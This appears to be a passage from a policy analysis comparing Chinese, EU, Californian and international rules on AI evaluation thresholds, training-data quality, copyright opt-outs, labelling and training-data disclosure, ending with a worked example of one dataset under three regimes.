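A fixed threshold is easier to enforce than an open-ended process. An inspector can repeat a test and compare the result with 90%, and a company cannot relax the limit after seeing its score. Small companies also know when they have done enough, whereas an open-ended process favours companies that can pay lawyers and consultants to justify their approach.

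The drawback is that no single threshold suits every harm, as the warfarin example shows. A regulator that sets separate thresholds needs one for each combination of harm and use, and has to keep them all up to date.

With a risk assessment process, companies can weigh severity, cover new products without a new edition of the standard, and find dangers that nobody has listed. The weakness is that companies choose their own limits. Two companies could follow the same process and keep complete records, yet one might accept one dangerous answer in 1,000 questions about medicines and the other one in 100,000. At a million such questions a day, the first would accept 1,000 dangerous answers and the second 10.

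Requiring everyone to meet the stricter limit would not be enough, because few companies could prove that they met it. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 answers without a failure, and pharmacists would have to check them. For such rare failures, it makes more sense to require specific safeguards, such as an automatic check against a database of drug interactions, and to test whether they work.

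Fixed thresholds therefore suit failures common enough to count, as long as someone other than the provider chooses the test questions. Severe and rare harms need a process instead, but companies should have to state before testing what risk they accept, and justify it to someone outside the company. The EU has adopted part of this approach. Providers of high-risk systems must define thresholds in advance, and developers that follow the Code must show theirs to the AI Office. The public may see only a summary, so patients and hospitals will often be unable to compare products.

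Nobody can yet show which approach prevents more harm, because the EU's high-risk duties have not started and China does not publish scores. Governments can use both approaches. SESEC reports that China has adopted the international standard on AI management systems as a national standard. A Chinese company can therefore have an auditor certify its processes, but it must still meet the 90% pass rate to conform to the Basic Requirements.

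## Training-data and labelling rules outside China

Outside China, binding rules on training data mostly require developers to use data that suit the people a system will affect, to disclose where the data came from, and to respect copyright. Voluntary standards describe how to manage data quality. Both rarely limit the share of harmful content in training data. Both also cover labelling, usually in far less detail than the Chinese standards.

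### Data quality under Article 10

Article 10 of the EU AI Act has the most demanding rules on data quality. It will bind providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, from December 2027 at the earliest. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, covers the data that developers use to train a model, to compare and tune versions, and to test the finished system. All of this data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system. For instance, a hiring tool trained on American CVs might undervalue a German apprenticeship.

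The article doesn't specify how much data is "sufficiently" representative, and matching the population's proportions may not be enough. Suppose 5% of qualified applicants are over 60, and a tool wrongly rejects 30% of them but only 5% of younger ones. Its overall error rate is 6.25%, which looks acceptable. A proportional test set of 2,000 qualified applicants would include only 100 older people, so the measured error rate for them could easily be anywhere from 21% to 39%. Measuring it to within three percentage points would take about 900 older applicants, so the provider should include more of them than a proportional sample would.

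Representative data can also be unfair. If an employer used to reject qualified women, a hiring tool trained on an accurate record of its decisions will learn to do the same. Article 10 therefore separately requires providers to look for and address biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. This applies especially to systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. For example, a hiring tool that rejects women reduces the number of women among new employees, and a later version trained on those employees' records may be even more biased.

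To find such biases, a provider may need to know applicants' ethnicity or health. A paragraph in the original Article 10 allowed providers to use this information only if other data would not work, and required them to restrict access to it and delete it afterwards. The 2026 law that postponed the Act's deadlines removed this paragraph, and Article 10 now refers to a new Article 4a. Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, explained why the European working group on data standards, which he convenes, had not addressed the original paragraph. The paragraph gave permission rather than imposing a requirement, and the group didn't know how to turn a phrase like "strictly necessary" into a technical rule.

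Article 10 requires providers to manage labelling, among other steps, in a way that suits the system's purpose. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the technical documentation must describe the labelling and cleaning procedures and make the data traceable. There is no examination for annotators, no compulsory second reviewer and no minimum sample. But an authority could object if too many labels were wrong, whereas a Chinese assessor mainly checks who labelled and reviewed each item.

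### The draft European standards

Two draft standards are meant to add technical detail. prEN 18284 covers dataset quality and governance and defines ways to measure representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. prEN 18283 covers bias.

The dataset standard covers data from planning and collection to release, maintenance and retirement, according to Davenport's outline of the June 2025 version. Annotations have their own chapter, which includes bias and poisoning. This makes sense because an attacker who cannot change applicants' CVs might still be able to change the labels that mark them as suitable. Test data should also be independent of the training data in meaning, according to the outline. If the test set contains training CVs with a few words changed, the model may score well only because it remembers them. The Chinese rules have no such safeguard for test question banks.

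The bias standard was less settled, and Davenport asked for help with its measures. Common measures of fairness can conflict. If 50% of applicants in one group are qualified and 30% in another, a tool that makes no mistakes will select applicants at those same rates. It treats every qualified person alike, but the provider could equalise the selection rates only by introducing mistakes. The draft covers only bias that the provider or user of a system did not intend, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). A deliberate choice of politically slanted sources would apparently fall outside it.

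Neither standard is finished. ETUC reported in February 2026 that the drafters aimed to send both to the Commission by 15 June, before the public consultation. Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, still listed them as under development in July in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The remaining steps can go quickly, though. The draft standard on quality management drew 1,288 comments and failed its vote in the consultation that closed in January 2026, but Portail Qualité listed the final version as published by July.

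The Commission blames the delays largely on a shortage of technical experts, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that it is also writing interim guidelines in case the standards miss the 2027 deadline. Some national guidance already exists. The *Data and data governance guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, refers companies to the draft standards and to the international ISO/IEC 5259 standards.

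### Public summaries of training data

Article 10 does not apply to general-purpose models as such, but the AI Act requires their providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Under the Commission's template, a provider must describe its main datasets, the kinds of data and their approximate size. It must also list the top 10% of the domains it crawled, by amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The size ranges reveal little, because one range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The list of domains is more useful. A large newspaper can check whether it appears, but an illustrator's small website probably won't be listed even if it was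 crawled. If a big image-sharing platform is listed, she still can't tell whether her drawings were taken from it. The Swiss institutions behind the open model Apertus published a completed summary in 2025.

California's binding law AB 2013 has required developers to publish summaries of their training data since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022, including free ones. According to Popular AI's newsletter article *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), the summaries must address 12 topics. Developers have to name the sources or owners of their datasets, describe the data and how they serve the system's purpose, and estimate the number of data points. They must also disclose whether the data include copyrighted works, personal information or aggregate information about consumers, and whether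 they bought or licensed any of the data. The other topics are data cleaning, the dates of collection and first use, and synthetic data.

California's AB 2013 has few exemptions, mainly for security, aviation and defence. According to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), the law may therefore cover companies that build generative AI for themselves or substantially modify someone else's model, as well as the large laboratories.

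OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published training-data disclosures under a California statute, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that the first ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic, described the data only broadly. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, according to Popular AI. Collection began around 2018. A reader can't tell from the summary which data trained which model, or whether a particular website was included.

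Courts are now considering how much more California can demand. The AI company xAI argues that the law forces it to speak, is too vague and would take its trade secrets without compensation. It says even a partial list of sources could show competitors which data to collect. California replies that the law requires only a high-level description and that xAI has not identified a secret it would have to reveal. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the state, arguing in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products.

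A federal judge refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026 because xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the law still applies. The trade-secret argument is weak against summaries as general as OpenAI's, since competitors could have guessed most of what OpenAI disclosed. It would be stronger against a requirement to list datasets in detail, but such a list would also help the public most.

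AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. California would probably have to use its unfair competition law against a company that published nothing or too little.

### Copyright and crawling

EU copyright law normally requires permission to copy a protected work. It makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content, unless the rights holder has expressly opted out. The copyright chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can respect these rules. artificialintelligenceact.eu summarises its five measures:

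1. Keep a copyright policy up to date and decide who is responsible for it.
2. Crawl only content that is lawfully accessible, without getting around paywalls, and exclude websites that European authorities have identified as persistent infringers.
3. Obey opt-outs that software can read, including robots.txt files.
4. Use technical measures to make infringing output less likely, and prohibit infringing uses in the model's terms.
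5. Give rights holders a contact point and deal fairly with their complaints.

Several of the Code's measures resemble the Chinese rules, which also require a copyright policy, respect for robots.txt and a complaints channel. The two differ more on pirated material. A signatory to the Code must exclude every website on the official list but doesn't have to sample other sites for piracy. Chinese providers have no such list and must check each source themselves against the 5% limit.

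Website-level opt-outs protect authors poorly. If a newspaper blocks crawlers but a blog that allows them copies its article, a crawler that obeys every robots.txt file will still collect the text. A site may also opt out a year after a company has copied it. The Apertus team removed previously crawled pages from its training data if the site had since opted out, so retroactive removal is possible, at least for developers who know where each page came from.

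Following the Code's copyright chapter doesn't guarantee that a company complies with copyright law, which national courts and the EU's Court of Justice interpret. Signing is also voluntary. In 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta signed none of the Code, but both must still comply with the AI Act and copyright law.

### Processes for managing data quality

The voluntary ISO/IEC 5259 series treats data quality as a management task, and companies can apply it to any kind of machine learning. Part 2 provides a way to describe and measure data quality (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2*, 2024). Part 3 contains requirements for managing and improving it, but "does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics" (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3*, 2024).

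For example, if 97,000 of 100,000 CVs in a dataset have a label, the labels are 97% complete. Each organisation decides whether that is enough for its purpose, so two companies could use the same measure and set very different minimums.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2024) describes Part 4, which covers the process itself. It includes guidance on how organisations should label data for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. For a hiring tool, a process of this kind would typically go as follows:

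1. Define what "suitable for the job" means and which evidence counts.
2. Write instructions with examples, and choose annotators who understand the job.
3. Label a trial batch, compare the annotators' answers and correct unclear instructions.
4. Label the rest, check a sample and fix the errors.
5. Record the version, the known weaknesses and the uses for which the data are suitable.

The trial batch can reveal disagreements between annotators that the Chinese standards may miss.

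The European bodies plan to adopt the ISO/IEC 5259 series. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2025) records a public consultation on Part 4 that ended in April 2025. Adoption alone would not create a presumption of conformity with Article 10. A company could also meet its own quality objectives under the series even if its data disadvantaged a small group of applicants.

American guidance puts more emphasis on security. NIST's 2024 guide to secure development of generative AI, SP 800-218A, advises developers to check data for poisoning, bias and tampering before training, and to track where the data came from when they know. In 2025, the Japan AI Safety Institute published a guidebook on managing data quality. All of this is guidance, and none of it sets a limit like China's 5%.

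### Duties to remove dangerous material

Very few of these texts tell developers to remove dangerous content before training. The table quotes the closest wording in each. The quotations for the Code of Practice come from the summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| Text | Closest wording | What it means for the data |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | "detect, prevent and mitigate possible biases" | Providers must deal with bias, not with dangerous knowledge |
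| Code of Practice, safety chapter | Safety measures "including filtering" | Signatories can filter or choose other suitable measures |
| Code of Practice, copyright chapter | Exclude "persistent copyright violators" | Signatories must leave out the listed websites |
| EU training summary | None | Providers describe what they did about illegal content |
| AB 2013 | None | Developers disclose whether and why they cleaned the data |
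| ISO/IEC 5259 | None in its stated scope | Organisations set their own quality objectives |
| NIST's generative AI profile | "Assess existence or levels" of weapons information and other harmful content | Advice to look for such content, with no duty to delete it |

The Code's only categorical exclusion concerns piracy. A developer can leave pathogen-making instructions in its training data and still follow the Code if its other measures reduce the risk enough.

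This flexibility is defensible for a model that stays on the company's servers, because the company can block dangerous answers. It is harder to defend for a model that anyone can download, because suppressed knowledge was much easier to restore in the biology experiments than knowledge filtered out of the training data. The Code requires safety measures to suit how a model is released, so the developer of a powerful open model would struggle to justify relying on refusals alone.

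Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in most countries, so developers have to delete them regardless of what AI standards require.

### Exclusion, representation and disclosure

The Chinese standards are mostly designed to keep prohibited content out of a model, while the European rules are mostly about representative data, lawful use and disclosure. There are exceptions on both sides.

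The Chinese rules also address quality and lawful use, for instance through requirements on multiple sources and personal information. Article 7 of the binding Interim Measures requires steps to make training data more accurate, objective and diverse. However, the detailed rules measure diversity by the number of sources or languages, not by whether the data represent the people a system will affect, so 50 websites written by young men in Beijing would count as 50 sources.

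In Europe, the copyright chapter excludes whole websites, and developers of the most capable models may need to filter training data to reduce systemic risks. Developers can also go further than the rules, as the Apertus team did by filtering out toxic text and personal information as well as respecting opt-outs.

The contrast is also between different kinds of product, because China's standard covers public chatbots and Article 10 covers high-risk uses such as hiring. Article 10 does not require the provider of an ordinary European chatbot to use representative data. The main differences from a Chinese chatbot are that the European provider must publish a summary and does not have to keep the share of prohibited content in its sources below a set maximum.

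The two aims can conflict. Suppose 10% of a corpus is written in a minority dialect, and a filter mistakes some of the dialect's ordinary words for insults. If the filter wrongly removes 30% of harmless documents in the dialect but only 2% of those in the standard language, the dialect's share of the harmless text falls to 7.4%. Neither of China's pass rates for filtered data would show this loss, because they measure only the bad documents that remain. A provider could detect it in an Article 10 examination by comparing the data before and after filtering.

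### One dataset under three sets of rules

Suppose a company collects 10 million posts from 50,000 careers websites and forums. It uses them to train a language model for public chatbots in China and Europe, and then to build a European tool that ranks job applicants. It voluntarily follows ISO/IEC 5259.

| Record | Chinese standards | EU rules | ISO/IEC 5259 | Can the company reuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
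| Web address and date of each post | Proof of origin | Origin of data; list of domains for the public summary | Supports traceability | Yes |
| Each site's robots.txt file | Proof that it respected refusals | Proof that it respected copyright opt-outs | Useful evidence, not a specific duty | Yes |
| Legal ground for personal information | Consent or another ground in Chinese law | A ground in EU data protection law; original purpose of collection | No legal test | The facts, but not the legal analysis |
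| Filtering log | Source checks and pass rates | Description of cleaning and of measures against illegal content | Data preparation | Partly |
| Labelling instructions and reviews | Required, with training and examination records | Description of labelling for the hiring tool | Labelling process | Mostly |
| Figures on age, sex and other groups | No equivalent requirement | Checks of representativeness and bias for the hiring tool | Possible quality measures | Between the EU and ISO only |

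If this were the company's only crawl and it were not a small or medium-sized firm, its European summary would list 5,000 domains. The Chinese standards do not require an equivalent public list, although providers that revise fine-tuning data over several rounds must publish a history of the changes. The EU has no counterpart to China's 5% limit, its provision on mixing foreign and domestic data, or its examination for annotators.

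These duties can conflict. One forum in the dataset has 250,000 posts, 200,000 of them by people over 50. Because 6% of the forum's posts are abusive, the Chinese standards require the company to reject the entire forum. Removing it would reduce the posts by people over 50 from 600,000 (6% of the full dataset) to 400,000 (4.1% of the remaining 9.75 million), so the hiring tool would have less evidence about older workers' careers. The company could find other sources or build separate European and Chinese datasets. Using the Chinese version everywhere would be cheaper, but the company might then have trouble showing that the hiring tool's data were sufficiently representative.

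Labels are harder to reuse than the records about them. The Chinese chatbot needs safety labels for content such as harm to the national image, while the hiring tool needs labels for suitable applicants. Both projects could use the same annotator instructions and review software, but people would have to do most of the labelling separately.

Recording robots.txt files requires the most foresight. A company can write a summary or measure the age balance of its data after the crawl, but it often can't recover the robots.txt file a site had on the day the crawler visited. Saving each file during the crawl takes almost no effort and provides evidence in both jurisdictions.
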